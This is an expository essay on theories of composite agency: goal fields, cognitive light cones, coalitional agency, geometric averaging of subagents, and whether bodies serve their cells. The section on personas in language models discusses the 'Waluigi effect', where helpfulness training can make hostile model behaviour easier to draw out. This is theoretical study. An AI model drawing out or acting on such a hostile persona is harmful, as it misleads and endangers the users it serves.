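### Direction from a larger structure

Babcock and McShea also try to explain how a system returns to its course. A dung beetle's brain contains the machinery for walking in a straight line, but not the information about which way to go, which the beetle gets from the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the dung pile. Because the light is still there wherever a beetle ends up, the beetle can return to its course after a stumble, which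 a fixed sequence of steps would not allow.

Babcock and McShea conclude that direction comes from a larger field that surrounds the thing being directed. In an embryo, these fields are mostly chemical gradients that extend across many cells and bring a cell back if it strays. Genes help produce the chemicals, but nothing inside a single cell contains the information about where that cell should go for the embryo to develop properly.

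To get from goals to agency, they compare two swimmers moving away from the shore, one carried out by a rip current and the other escaping noisy children. They suggest that the second swimmer's wish for quiet is a large pattern of neural activity that directs the smaller centres of motor control within it. Since the pattern and the centres are both parts of the swimmer, she is directing herself. On this account, a system is an agent to the extent that the fields guiding it are inside it, and its degree of agency depends on how many such fields it has and how deeply they are nested. A rock falling down a well has a goal in a minimal sense, because gravity directs it to the bottom, but it has hardly any agency because it controls no part of itself. A bacterium has more agency than the rock because it controls its flagellum.

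This makes it easy, perhaps too easy, for a whole to be more of an agent than its parts. A body contains all the fields inside its cells and the fields around them, so if we count nested fields, a whole can never score below its parts. On Watson's scale, by contrast, a whole can score below zero, as the army of conscripts did.

*Mind Everywhere* accepts that fields help to explain development but says they are not sufficient, because we also need to know how cells interpret them. Babcock and McShea themselves say that a field alone does not determine which things will respond to it. For example, a pebble under the same sky as the beetle stays where it is. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), which challenges the theory, classes it among those that explain the goals of living things without using norms. The light explains how the beetle keeps its course, but not why leaving the pile is better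 for it than staying.

### The size of a goal

The biologist Michael Levin compares wholes and parts by the size of their goals. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) uses "goal" in the engineer's sense of a state that a feedback system works to reach or maintain. Levin defines an individual's boundary by the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to affect. He calls this region a cognitive light cone, after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can influence one another. A tick's region is tiny because the tick senses only what is next to it and has little memory. A dog remembers much more, but we cannot get it to care about what will happen two weeks from now or several miles away. People may plan decades ahead and try to affect the whole planet.

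By this measure, a body has larger goals than its cells. When a salamander regrows a leg, the cells stop growing once the leg is complete, although the length of a leg is not a property of any single cell. The body also maintains its organs for decades, often much longer than their cells live. Levin describes cancer as a change in the other direction, from the body's larger goals to the cell's smaller ones. A cell that loses contact with its neighbours treats the rest of the body as its environment, and its growth may kill both the body and itself within a year.

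Levin argues that healthy cells are just as selfish as cancer cells, but that the self they maintain is larger. Watson instead judges a body by the goals its cells have as individuals. For example, some cells in an embryo's hand die so that the fingers can separate. On Levin's account, these cells have achieved a goal of the larger self, whereas on Watson's, their deaths are a loss that gains for other cells have to outweigh.

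The size of a goal can be measured, at least in a simulation. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* uses the farthest distance that a simulated cell can take as the target for its activity, and finds that this distance initially increases if cells share their stress. Comparing very different systems is harder because goals extend over both space and time. If one system regulates a city for an hour and another regulates a garden for a century, the first has the larger goal in space and the second has the larger goal in time.

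Size is also a poor guide to skill. The controls that keep a national power grid stable act over a much larger area than a mouse does, but they can do far fewer things. *Mind Everywhere* therefore also ranks agents by many other properties, including whether they learn and whether they can reach a goal by methods they have never used before. It holds that only experiments that disturb a system can reveal such abilities, since a system that lacks them may still behave in ways that look complex and purposeful.

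### When it helps to treat a group as an agent

When we take Dennett's intentional stance, we predict what a system will do from its beliefs and desires, without having to find a goal inside the system or a field around it. For example, we expect a chess player to move her queen out of danger because she wants to win and can see the threat. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this stance from two others that Dennett describes. In the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its physical properties. In the design stance, we predict from what it is designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set.

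*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a definition by MacDermott and colleagues that turns this view into a measure. On their definition, behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the system does what is best for that goal. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores lowest for the goal of reaching the cheese, and one that always takes the single best turn scores highest. But a mouse that heads for the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. All three goals predict the same path, and we could tell them apart only by changing the maze or the food.

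Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, makes the stance more practical by asking which methods change a system's behaviour with the least effort and knowledge. To change a mechanical clock's behaviour, we have to alter its parts. We only need to change a thermostat's setting, and we can use rewards with a dog and arguments with a person. We can apply the same test to a whole and its parts. If raising the price of petrol makes a delivery company buy electric vans, we have changed what thousands of employees do without knowing what any of them believes.

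Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems composed of humans and AIs, proposed in 2024 that a collective be treated as a higher-level agent if modelling it as an agent predicts its behaviour well. When such modelling is useful on at least two levels, as with a company and its departments, he calls it hierarchical agency. He thinks the subject lacks a good mathematical theory, as conflict did when people knew about it only from military manuals and board games.

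Kulveit requires such a theory to represent wholes and parts by the same type of mathematical object, which many existing theories don't do. The economics of institutions, for instance, often treats people as agents but the institution that joins them as a set of rules. We then can't ask whether the institution is more of an agent than its members, or treat it as a member of something larger. Kulveit also wants a theory in which each level can have its own beliefs, and goals about other levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Richard Ngo's idea of coalitional agency also concerns groups that divide into smaller groups.

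Kulveit sees some promise in active inference, the part of Friston's work that deals with action, because it represents nearly everything as a kind of belief. As he explains to Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a system can reduce the error in a prediction by changing either the prediction or the world. Someone who predicts that they will soon be holding a cup of tea can make this true by picking one up. But a system that only reduced its errors would just make its surroundings more predictable. To give it preferences, the theory adds predictions that never change, such as that the body will be at a normal temperature, so the person has to act when it is not. In Kulveit's view, evolution fixed the basic predictions of this kind, so for animals the norm in this theory comes from natural selection.

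He also hopes that a good theory will be able to express whether a higher-level agent is kind to the agents that compose it. On his account, something can be an agent without being kind to its parts, so the conscripting army could be an unkind agent. Watson counts a whole as an agent only if it serves its parts, which the army does not. The two uses of "agent" are compatible, but a manager who wants to predict a company needs the first, while an employee deciding whether to join it needs the second.

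### Two players who flip coins

A toy model written in reply to Kulveit gives one answer to when several agents have a single intention. Its author offers it only as an extremely simple sketch. In the model, an agent's decision shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, would make that decision better than every alternative. If *P*(*o* | *d*) is the probability that the agent gives to outcome *o* after decision *d*, and *u*(*o*) is the value of that outcome, the expected utility is

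*U*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *d*) *u*(*o*)

The agent's actual decision must have a strictly higher *U* than any other. For a group, we treat the members' choices as one joint decision and everyone outside the group as part of the world.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have a coin that they can place heads up, place tails up or flip, and both flip. To find out whether Ann's decision shows intent, we can suppose that she wants the coins to match, with a utility of 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. We can also suppose she believes that Ben will foresee any deliberate choice she makes and do the opposite.

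| Ann's decision | What she believes Ben will do | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Flip | Flip | ½ |

Flipping is Ann's only best decision, so she has intent. Ben also has intent if he wants the coins to differ and believes that Ann will copy any deliberate choice he makes. Neither would have intent without these beliefs. If Ann thought that Ben would do the same thing whatever she did, the value of flipping would be the average of the values of heads and tails, which cannot be higher than both.

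The pair as a whole has nobody left to outguess. If both flip, the four possible outcomes are equally likely, and the expected utility is

*U*(both flip) = ¼ [*u*(HH) + *u*(HT) + *u*(TH) + *u*(TT)]

The expected utility of flipping both coins is an average over the four outcomes, so it cannot exceed the utility of the best one, and the pair could always do at least as well by choosing that outcome. No utility function makes flipping both coins uniquely best, so Ann and Ben have intent individually but not jointly. If both had deliberately chosen heads, they would have joint intent, because a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for everything else makes that decision uniquely best.

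The answer changes if we add a third person, Carl, who tries to guess both coins. Suppose the pair wants Carl to be wrong and believes that he foresees every deliberate choice. He is then always right if neither of them flips, right half the time if one does, and right a quarter of the time if both do. Flipping both coins gives the pair its best chance of fooling him, ¾. The pair now has joint intent, although Ann and Ben act exactly as before.

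The model is also very permissive. If two strangers each happen to choose heads for unrelated reasons, they too have joint intent. The test shows only that one agent could have intended the result, not that the two players were coordinating. Evidence of coordination would have to come from how they responded to changes, as it did with the drivers and the tree. Joint intent also doesn't mean that the players benefit, since the utility function that fits the pair may give its highest value to an outcome they both hate.

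### Is agency in the observer?

If a group is an agent whenever it helps us to treat it as one, agency may seem to be a fact about us rather than the group. Abel and colleagues accept that agency is relative to a frame of reference. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency, but treat adapting to a goal as a separate fourth condition. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not determine.

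When a person uses a stick, we can draw the system's boundary to include the stick or leave it out. What counts as the source of an action depends on which variables we include in our causal model. If a system follows a fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs, we can call it adaptive because its responses vary, or not adaptive because the rule stays the same.

Goals are the hardest case, because every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if that were its goal, and we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have long known that a utility of zero for every outcome is consistent with anything a system does. The toy model avoids this case by not allowing ties, but in general we need a further principle, such as preferring goals that are simple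 or that help us predict behaviour. Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument for their view and leave a formal proof to later work.

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) gives the example of a gas in two chambers. A demon operates a door between them, letting molecules pass only from right to left. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up on the left, so the gas behaves as if it had the goal of shrinking. But the demon has to remember where each molecule came from. If we include its memory in the system, different starting states lead to different final states, and the system no longer behaves as if it had a goal. Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing what to leave out of the system.

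In a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that Abel and colleagues make agency a property of a perspective, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of a system. Many people will dislike that consequence, but the objection does not show that it is false. Kagan and colleagues mainly argue that outward behaviour can mislead us about what produces it. A good poker player may lose because of bad cards, and a system may imitate an agent by quite different means.

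Kagan and colleagues propose looking at how a system processes information. Some systems only react to their current input. Others also have a memory but always use it in the same way, and a third class changes its own rules as a result of its past activity. They consider belonging to the third class necessary for agency, but not sufficient. The masses with yielding springs seem to belong to it while the springs are changing, but not once the springs have stopped changing, which is when Watson's score is taken.

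This test also requires choosing a boundary. A simple thermostat is not in the third class, but a thermostat together with an engineer who keeps improving its program is. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are often unclear, especially when one system is inside another, as is always the case when we compare a whole with its parts.

However, a property can be relative to a frame without being up to the observer. A passenger's speed is different relative to the train and to the platform, but once we choose one, anyone can measure it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure because it only shows how well a formal model fits a system. But we can test how well a given model fits. In Samengo's example, if the demon stops working at weekends, a prediction that the gas will keep shrinking will be wrong on Saturday. Watson takes a similar position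 on the choice of variables to observe.

Frame-dependence is a more serious problem when we compare a whole with its parts. If we describe cells by their chemistry and the body by its goals, we will find that only the body is an agent, but that result comes from using two different frames. Kulveit's requirement that wholes and parts be the same type of object rules out this mistake. We still have to choose one frame for both, though, and a body may be more of an agent than its cells in one frame and less of one in another.

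## The view that every member must gain

On the coalition view, a composite agent is a coalition that its members benefit from joining, as an employee might benefit from joining a company. It must therefore meet the condition of unanimous gain, which is that every member does at least as well in the coalition as on its own.

### One theory for every scale

The view grew out of coalitional agency, a proposal that Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, made in 2025. It holds that an agent consists of subagents that both compete and cooperate, and that each subagent consists of smaller ones. Ngo sees many similarities between the parts of a person's mind, whole people, companies, countries and civilisations, so he expects a good theory of agency to apply to all of them. He calls such a theory scale-free. He prefers "coalitional" to "hierarchical" because a theory can be hierarchical without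 being scale-free, for example if it has three layers that each work differently.

Ngo's other, more specific reason is that the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, within a person as well as between people. As Ngo understands active inference, it treats the parts of one agent as cooperating but allows separate agents to scheme and bargain with one another. Ngo thinks nothing justifies treating one level differently.

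Animals are weaker support for the idea than they may seem. A cell's volume grows faster than the surface through which it takes in food and gets rid of waste, so a large animal has to consist of many cells whether or not coalitions are good at pursuing goals. It is also odd to speak of a liver cell joining a coalition. Ngo's earlier post *Coalitional agency* assumes that subagents understand their situation and look after their own interests, and Ngo concedes that this is less plausible at lower levels. But a cell can be better off in a body without knowing it, so the condition that every member gains can apply even where the bargaining account does not.

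### Adding up the members' utilities

Economists have a standard account of how several agents can form one. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved an aggregation theorem about members who each maximise expected utility and agree on the probabilities. Suppose that the group also maximises expected utility, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

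*U*(*o*) = Σ *w*ᵢ *U*ᵢ(*o*) + constant

Here *U*ᵢ(*o*) is the value of outcome *o* to member *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that member's weight. If the group must also prefer any option that some members prefer and none oppose, all the weights can be positive.

Ngo considers this too inflexible. Suppose two people want to share some cakes, and each values cake in proportion to the amount they get. Maximising a weighted sum of their utilities gives every cake to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, the group is indifferent to how the cakes are divided, so even a tiny bribe could decide the split. The two might want their group to value fairness, but a weighted sum can't represent that preference. They could toss a coin for all the cakes, but a group that maximises expected utility cannot prefer the toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would be tempted to break the agreement.

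The example depends heavily on utility being proportional to the number of cakes. If each person's utility were the square root of that number, a group with equal weights would divide ten cakes evenly, because an even split gives a total utility of 2√5, or about 4.5, while giving all ten to one person gives √10, or about 3.2. Even with proportional utilities, both people might agree beforehand to give all the cakes to whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply, each risking getting nothing for an even chance of more than twice as much. Defenders of the weighted sum can add that, under Harsanyi's assumptions, if a deal doesn't maximise any such sum, there is usually another deal that is better for everyone.

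Ngo accepts that the sum works in these idealised cases, but objects that people bargaining this way have reason to lie about their costs, and to leave once they learn that they will get nothing. He would rather build groups from incentive-compatible procedures, in which each member does best by taking part honestly. The best-known example is cutting a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses a piece. For larger coalitions he suggests markets to make predictions, auctions to choose actions and votes to settle values. It is less clear what a group run this way believes or wants. Ngo hopes that we could treat the market's prices as its beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals, but he describes the whole proposal as tentative.

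### A group as an average of its members

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) formalizes the condition that every member must gain. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, an agent gives high probability to the outcomes it tends to bring about. Member *i*'s welfare from outcome *o* is log *P*ᵢ(*o*), the natural logarithm of the probability that the member gives to *o*. Welfare is therefore close to zero for an outcome that the member almost always brings about, and very negative for one that it nearly rules out.

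Despite Ngo's doubts about weighted sums, the group's utility is a weighted sum of these logarithms, with weights *β*ᵢ that add up to 1. But the group does not simply choose the outcome with the highest sum. It turns the sum back into probabilities:

*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × Π *P*ᵢ(*o*)^*β*ᵢ

Π means a product over all members, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a weighted geometric average of the members' probabilities. If one member gives an outcome a probability near zero, the group will rarely bring it about, so each member has something close to a veto.

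A member's welfare gap is the difference between what it can expect in the group and what it can expect alone:

Δᵢ = Σ *P*(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*) − Σ *P*ᵢ(*o*) log *P*ᵢ(*o*)

Both sums run over all outcomes and use the member's own standard, log *P*ᵢ. Unanimous gain requires that no member's gap is negative, and strict unanimous gain requires that every gap is positive.

Suppose that Dora and Emil plan their Saturdays. On her own, Dora goes to the cinema 70% of the time, goes hiking 29.9% of the time, and almost never goes to the opera. Emil likes the cinema just as much, but his second choice is the opera and he almost never hikes. Their preferences carry equal weight.

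| Who decides | Hike | Opera | Cinema | Dora's expected log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora alone | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.700 | −0.618 |
| Emil alone | 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.700 | −1.207 × 0.001 − 6.908 × 0.299 − 0.357 × 0.700 = −2.316 |
| Geometric average | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.953 | −0.531 |
| Arithmetic average | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.700 | −1.467 |

To get the geometric average, we first take √(0.299 × 0.001), which is about 0.0173, for both the hike and the opera. The cinema stays at 0.700. The three numbers add up to about 0.735, and we divide each by this total to get the probabilities in the table. Dora's expected log-probability rises from −0.618 to −0.531, and by symmetry so does Emil's. Both gain because they share a favourite and each gives almost no probability to the other's second choice.

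Whether every member gains also depends on the weights. If Dora has 90% of the weight, her expected log-probability is −0.535, slightly worse than with equal weights, while Emil's falls to −1.630, which is worse than he would do on his own.

### When everyone can gain

Lee and colleagues prove that strict unanimous gain is impossible if there are only two outcomes. Suppose that Dora and Emil can only hike or stay at home. If *x*ᵢ is the probability that member *i* gives to hiking, and *x* is the group's, the gap simplifies to

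Δᵢ = (*x* − *x*ᵢ) log [*x*ᵢ / (1 − *x*ᵢ)]

A member who usually hikes gains only if the group hikes even more often than that member does. But the group's probability of hiking always lies between its members' probabilities. If Dora hikes 90% of the time and Emil 60%, together they hike about 79% of the time, so Emil gains 0.075 and Dora loses 0.250. If Emil hikes 20% of the time instead, together they hike 60% of the time, and both lose.

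An arithmetic average rules out unanimous gain however many outcomes there are. It amounts to drawing lots each Saturday for who decides, so Dora ends up at the opera 15% of the time. To see why someone must always lose, we can rewrite the gap as

Δᵢ = *H*(*P*ᵢ) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *P*ᵢ)

where *H* is entropy, here a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the group's distribution is from the member's and is never negative. An arithmetic average of different distributions has a higher entropy than its members have on average. The weighted average of their gaps is therefore negative, so at least one gap is too.

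With three or more outcomes, the geometric average can benefit every member of a group of any size. The construction by Lee and colleagues generalises the example of Dora and Emil. Each member strongly favours one shared outcome, gives a small probability to a private one and nearly rules out everyone else's private outcome. If the probabilities of the private outcomes are small enough, every member gains whatever the weights, as long as no member has all the weight. This construction needs one more outcome than there are members, but three outcomes are enough for a group of any size, because its members could be slightly different versions of Dora and Emil.

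Some sets of members cannot form such a group with any weights. Suppose that three people choose among three actions, and each has a different favourite, which they do 80% of the time, splitting the rest equally between the other two actions. Each person gains only if the group does their favourite action more than 80% of the time, and the group can do this for at most one of them.

### Dividing the members further

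A scale-free theory should still work when we look inside the members, and in one respect this theory does. If we replace Dora with several parts whose distributions have hers as their geometric average, and divide her weight among them accordingly, the group's distribution stays the same.

Dora's parts may not share her gain, however. Suppose she consists of two parts with equal weight. One goes hiking about 75% of the time and to the cinema 25% of the time, and the other goes to the cinema 94% of the time. Both parts lose in the group with Emil, although Dora as a whole gains. The expected log-probability falls from −0.579 to −1.469 for the part that likes hiking, and from −0.222 to −0.325 for the part that likes the cinema. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that in any group where every member gains, a member can be divided into parts that do not all gain. A body could therefore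 be a coalition that benefits all its organs but not all its cells.

The gain remains if the new parts are identical or nearly identical to the old member. But we cannot produce a unanimous group by taking any whole and treating slight variations of it as the members. Except in a special case, very small variations cannot all gain, because to a first approximation their gaps average to zero.

Finding a set of parts is easier than finding one in which every member gains. Lee and colleagues show that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability is the geometric average of as many different members as we like, and we can choose some of them in advance. So the fact that a whole can be described in terms of subagents is no evidence that it is a coalition. A group whose members all strictly gain, for example, cannot be equally likely to bring about every outcome, because nobody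 strictly gains from complete randomness.

### Is log-probability a fair measure of welfare?

Dora does better with Emil than alone only because, when alone, she doesn't do what is best by her own measure. If she went to the cinema every Saturday, her expected log-probability would be log 0.7, or −0.357, which beats the −0.531 she gets with Emil. She could also beat it without giving up hiking. If she squared her probabilities and rescaled them to add up to 1, she would still hike 15% of the time and would score −0.488.

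Lee and colleagues prove that making a distribution more extreme in this way always raises its expected log-probability, unless the agent gave all outcomes the same probability. They use this result in their proof about dividing members, where an agent gains by joining a more extreme version of itself. But the result is also a reason to doubt the measure, since an agent could get this kind of benefit without any partners.

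In the formula with entropy, the divergence is never negative, so a member can gain only if the group is more predictable than the member is alone. In the example, entropy falls by about 0.40 and the divergence is about 0.31, so the gain is about 0.09. A more settled routine might be an improvement for Dora if she sometimes hikes because she isn't quite sure what she wants, but not if she hikes because she likes variety. We could allow for this by adding the entropy of her Saturdays to her welfare, but then her own distribution would be the best one possible for her, and she would lose by joining any group that behaved differently.

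Lee and colleagues justify their measure by appealing to how neural networks learn. Training adjusts a network's probabilities so that it gives a high log-probability to a fixed set of training text. The welfare gap instead keeps a member's probabilities fixed and changes the outcomes. Predicting well is different from getting what one wants. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 90% scores well if it rains, even if she was hoping for sunshine.

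The general definition allows a member's welfare to differ from its probabilities. A member then gains if the group makes the outcomes it values more likely, whatever it tends to do alone, so every member can gain even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose that Dora nearly always hikes but would rather be at the opera, while Emil nearly always goes to the opera but would rather hike. The geometric average of their probabilities is an even split, which leaves both better off. The impossibility result for two outcomes therefore depends on measuring welfare by log-probability and does not apply to groups in general.

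### Personas in language models

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to large language models. They treat a model as a geometric average of personas and try to explain the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can make it easier to get hostile behaviour out of it. They prove that if the helpful persona gains weight while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes, an opposing persona must also gain weight to offset it, provided that no persona aligned with the helpful one loses any. They also argue that bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it works better than only strengthening the helpful one. These results concern small changes in an idealised model, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found such personas inside a real network.

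Ren, Lee and Kondor, in *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, measured the welfare gap in three trained language models. They divided each model's components into groups, and a division passed if no group had a negative gap. Random divisions passed often in one model, rarely in another and never in the third, but a search algorithm found a division that passed in almost every setting. When they scrambled the models' parameters, both methods mostly failed to find divisions that passed. The gap therefore seems to reflect something that training produces, but Ren and colleagues leave open whether this is related to subagents.

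### The total or every member

Watson and the coalition view both judge a whole by the standards of its parts, but the coalition view requires every member to gain, while Watson requires only that the total improve. In the example with three balls, the second link improved the total but left ball C worse off than if it had stayed out of the coalition. In the network of four parts, the two views agree, because every part has a higher utility when all four are in the same state than when the pairs are opposed.

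With the same goals and baseline, a whole in which every member gains must also have a positive total, so unanimous gain is the stricter condition. Its advantage is that we never need to compare one member's welfare with another's. If we measured Dora's welfare in units a tenth of the size, her gap would be ten times as large but keep the same sign, whereas a total might change from negative to positive. Its disadvantage is that a single loser disqualifies a whole, however much the others gain.

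The two views also tend to use different baselines. Lee and colleagues compare what each member does with what it would do if it alone determined the outcome, while Watson compares the whole with another arrangement in which the parts still interfere with one another. A cell in a crowded colony is usually constrained by its neighbors already, so it has less to lose by joining a body than a cell living alone with plenty of food.

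A coalition can also be unstable even when every member gains from it. In the earlier example of animals that help one another, every member of the group with three helpers does better than it would in a group without any, yet each helper would have six offspring instead of five if it stopped helping. Dora can similarly gain by lying. If she pretends that she goes to the cinema 99.8% of the time, and the group averages this false report with Emil's true one, her real expected log-probability rises from −0.531 to −0.490. The geometric average therefore lacks incentive compatibility, the property Ngo wanted coalitions to have when he objected to weighted sums.

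## Whose goals count, and compared with what

Watson judges a whole by the total gain of its parts. Anyone who uses this definition to score a body has to decide what its parts are, what goals they have, how to add up their successes and which other arrangement to compare the body with. If different choices give opposite answers, the score may not measure anything about the body.

### Has fitness only moved?

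Watson himself compares taking the norm from the parts to "robbing Peter to pay Paul". When the parts are cells whose goals are to survive and reproduce, a critic can say that he still relies on fitness, only one level down.

How serious this is depends on how we measure a cell's fitness. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to do it for groups of genetically identical cells. The first counts how fast the cells multiply inside one group. The second counts how fast they would multiply if they could not form groups. The third follows all the cells over many generations of groups, including the cells that die when a group dies.

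Suppose a small organism grows from one cell to eight in three days. Two of the eight cells then start new organisms, and the other six die. Cells of the same kind that cannot form groups divide once a day, but half of them die each day.

| What we count | Growth in three days |
|---|---|
| Cells inside one organism | 8-fold |
| Cells that cannot form groups | none |
| All cells, over whole life cycles | 2-fold |
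| Organisms | 2-fold |

The last two rows agree because the number of cells must double whenever the number of organisms doubles and the mix of small and large ones stays the same. Bourrat and colleagues prove that cells and the groups they form always have equal fitness if we measure both over the same events and the mix of group sizes becomes stable. In experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, groups evolved to leave more offspring groups while their cells seemed to become less fit, but the researchers had measured the groups over a whole life cycle and the cells over only part of one.

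This result strengthens the critic's case. If we count cells over whole life cycles, how well a body serves its cells equals how fit the body is, so Watson has just measured the body's fitness. The two measures differ if we count only the cells inside one body, but then we would have to call a fast-growing tumour a success.

Watson can reply that the two numbers coincide only for wholes that reproduce, which ecosystems and newly formed groups of cells may not do. The critic is therefore right about a mouse, since judging it by the fitness of its cells relies on selection as much as judging it by its own fitness. But the objection fails in the cases where Watson mainly wanted to do without the whole's fitness, because the whole doesn't yet have one.

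Another problem is that a whole can change the goals of its parts. Watson describes a part's goal as what it normally does. Nerve cells in an adult do not normally divide, so by this definition a body that stops them from dividing does not work against their goals. By the same reasoning, an army could raise its score by training its soldiers to look forward to dying in battle. We can avoid this by using the goals the parts had before they were organised, but then we are judging a nerve cell by the goals of an ancestor that lived on its own.

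### Genes, cells or organs

A system's score also depends on how we divide it into parts, as the four-part network shows. Its parts flipped one at a time, so two opposed pairs could get stuck at an energy of −3. If we instead divide the network into two parts, each a pair that flips as a unit, flipping either pair takes the energy straight from −3 to −5. The network then reaches the best configuration from every start, even with its original links, so the gain from the learned links falls from 0.25 to zero.

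In this case we can't freely choose how to divide the system. If the parts flip one at a time, the description with two parts predicts moves that never happen. An animal is a harder case because several divisions can be accurate at once. Its cells divide and die individually, and its organs grow and fail as units.

Bourrat and Barron's test could narrow the choice to parts that would keep going if someone moved them to a random place in their normal surroundings, which would rule out most genes and organs. They describe crediting a part with a goal that belongs only to a larger whole as a form of the metonymic fallacy. We may commit this fallacy if we score a body by how well its heart pumps.

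However, the test doesn't always yield a single way to divide a system into parts. A human chromosome fails if we move it around the whole cell, but it passes in a limited sense if we move it only within the nucleus, because it carries its own starting sites for copying. Human tissue generally fails, but researchers have successfully rearranged and grafted the tissue of planarian flatworms. The test also depends on whether a part can survive and reproduce, so using it to choose the parts brings these two goals back in.

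We also have to decide what belongs to the body. A project description by the John Templeton Foundation treats the internal diversity of organisms, including the microbes in a mammal's gut, as essential to their proper functioning. If we count those microbes as parts, an antibiotic that saves a patient's life may lower the body's score by killing huge numbers of them.

A score that depends on how we divide a system into parts can still be a matter of fact. A town may be crowded in people per room but not in people per square kilometre, and we can check both claims. But whether a mouse is an agent has no answer until we specify the parts we are comparing it with, such as its cells.

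### Adding up gains and losses

Suppose three parts, A, B and C, each have a welfare of 4, and a new organisation changes their welfare to 7, 7 and 0. The total rises from 12 to 14, although C is destroyed.

| Rule for combining welfare | Before | After | Is the change an improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 7 + 7 + 0 = 14 | Yes |
| Sum, with C's welfare in units half the size | 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 | 7 + 7 + 0 = 14 | No |
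| Welfare of the worst-off part | 4 | 0 | No |
| Product | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 7 × 7 × 0 = 0 | No |

The second row changes only the units for C's welfare, but this reverses the verdict. A sum is therefore meaningful only if every part's welfare is measured on the same scale.

Some systems have a common scale for comparing how well their parts do. We can compare the energy stored in two springs, or the number of living descendants of two cells. Organs have no such scale. A heart moves a certain amount of blood per minute and a kidney filters a certain amount of fluid, but no fact determines how much extra filtering makes up for a weaker heartbeat. If we divide a body into organs, we can still say whether each one does better or worse, but not whether the total has improved.

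Multiplying the parts' welfare scores avoids the problem of units. If we double all of C's numbers, both products double, so their order stays the same. But one part with a welfare of zero makes the product zero. A large body always contains some dying cells, so every large body would get the worst possible score.

### Cells that kill themselves

Bodies routinely destroy their own parts. *Bacterial death and TRADD-N domains help define novel apoptosis and immunity mechanisms* reviews where programmed cell death occurs. The process separates the digits of an embryo and eliminates cells that have damaged DNA or are infected by viruses. It also occurs in plants, fungi and some multicellular bacteria.

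*Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* describes such deaths using loss functions, which measure how far a system is from doing well. A cell's death lowers the organism's loss function and raises the cell's. This is the case of 7, 7 and 0, with the dead cell as C. How much C loses varies, because an infected cell may have had little time left, while a healthy cell between two fingers could have lived on and divided.

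One reply is that the cell's goal may be its inclusive fitness, which takes in its effect on relatives. In a clonal group, as *Multicellularity in animals* explains, a gene for self-sacrifice can spread whenever the benefit to the others exceeds the cost. Relatedness, *r*, is the probability that two individuals share a gene that they inherited from a common ancestor. If C's goal is to spread its genes, we can count the gains of the other parts as its own after multiplying them by *r*:

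C's gain = −4 + *r* × (3 + 3)

For clones, *r* is 1 and C gains 2. The same calculation for A gives 3 + 1 × (3 − 4), which is also 2. Every part of a clonal body thus gains as much as the total does, so Watson's definition and the condition of unanimous gain give the same result. For full siblings, *r* is ½ and C loses 1, because C gains only if *r* is greater than two-thirds.

*Suicidal selection* gives a reason to think that this goal can be the cell's own, even before the cell belongs to a body. It simulates single-celled organisms that belong to no larger organism and evolve to kill themselves only because their deaths help their relatives. When the benefits went directly to kin and the simulation used its strictest standard of kinship, an average of 7.58% of the cells killed themselves. With a standard so loose that practically every cell counted as kin, only 0.05% did. However, we have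 again taken the goal from natural selection.

### Workers that leave no offspring

The reply is weaker for sterile workers in an insect colony, because they are usually not clones of the members that reproduce. A worker may gain or lose by being sterile, depending on how closely she is related to the young she raises and how many more of them survive with her help. Bourrat and colleagues compare workers that lay their own eggs to cancer cells, since both can threaten the larger group. A colony may have a high total because it produces far more young than the same insects would on their own, even though some members would do better by breaking its rules.

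Most cells in an animal's body are sterile in a similar sense, and *The fitness costs of reproductive specialization scale inversely with organismal size* calculates what this costs. In its model, an organism grows from one cell to *N* cells by repeated doubling. A fraction *p* of these cells can found new organisms, and the rest are sterile. Compared with an organism in which every cell reproduces, the population's growth rate falls by the fraction

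cost = −ln *p* / ln *N*

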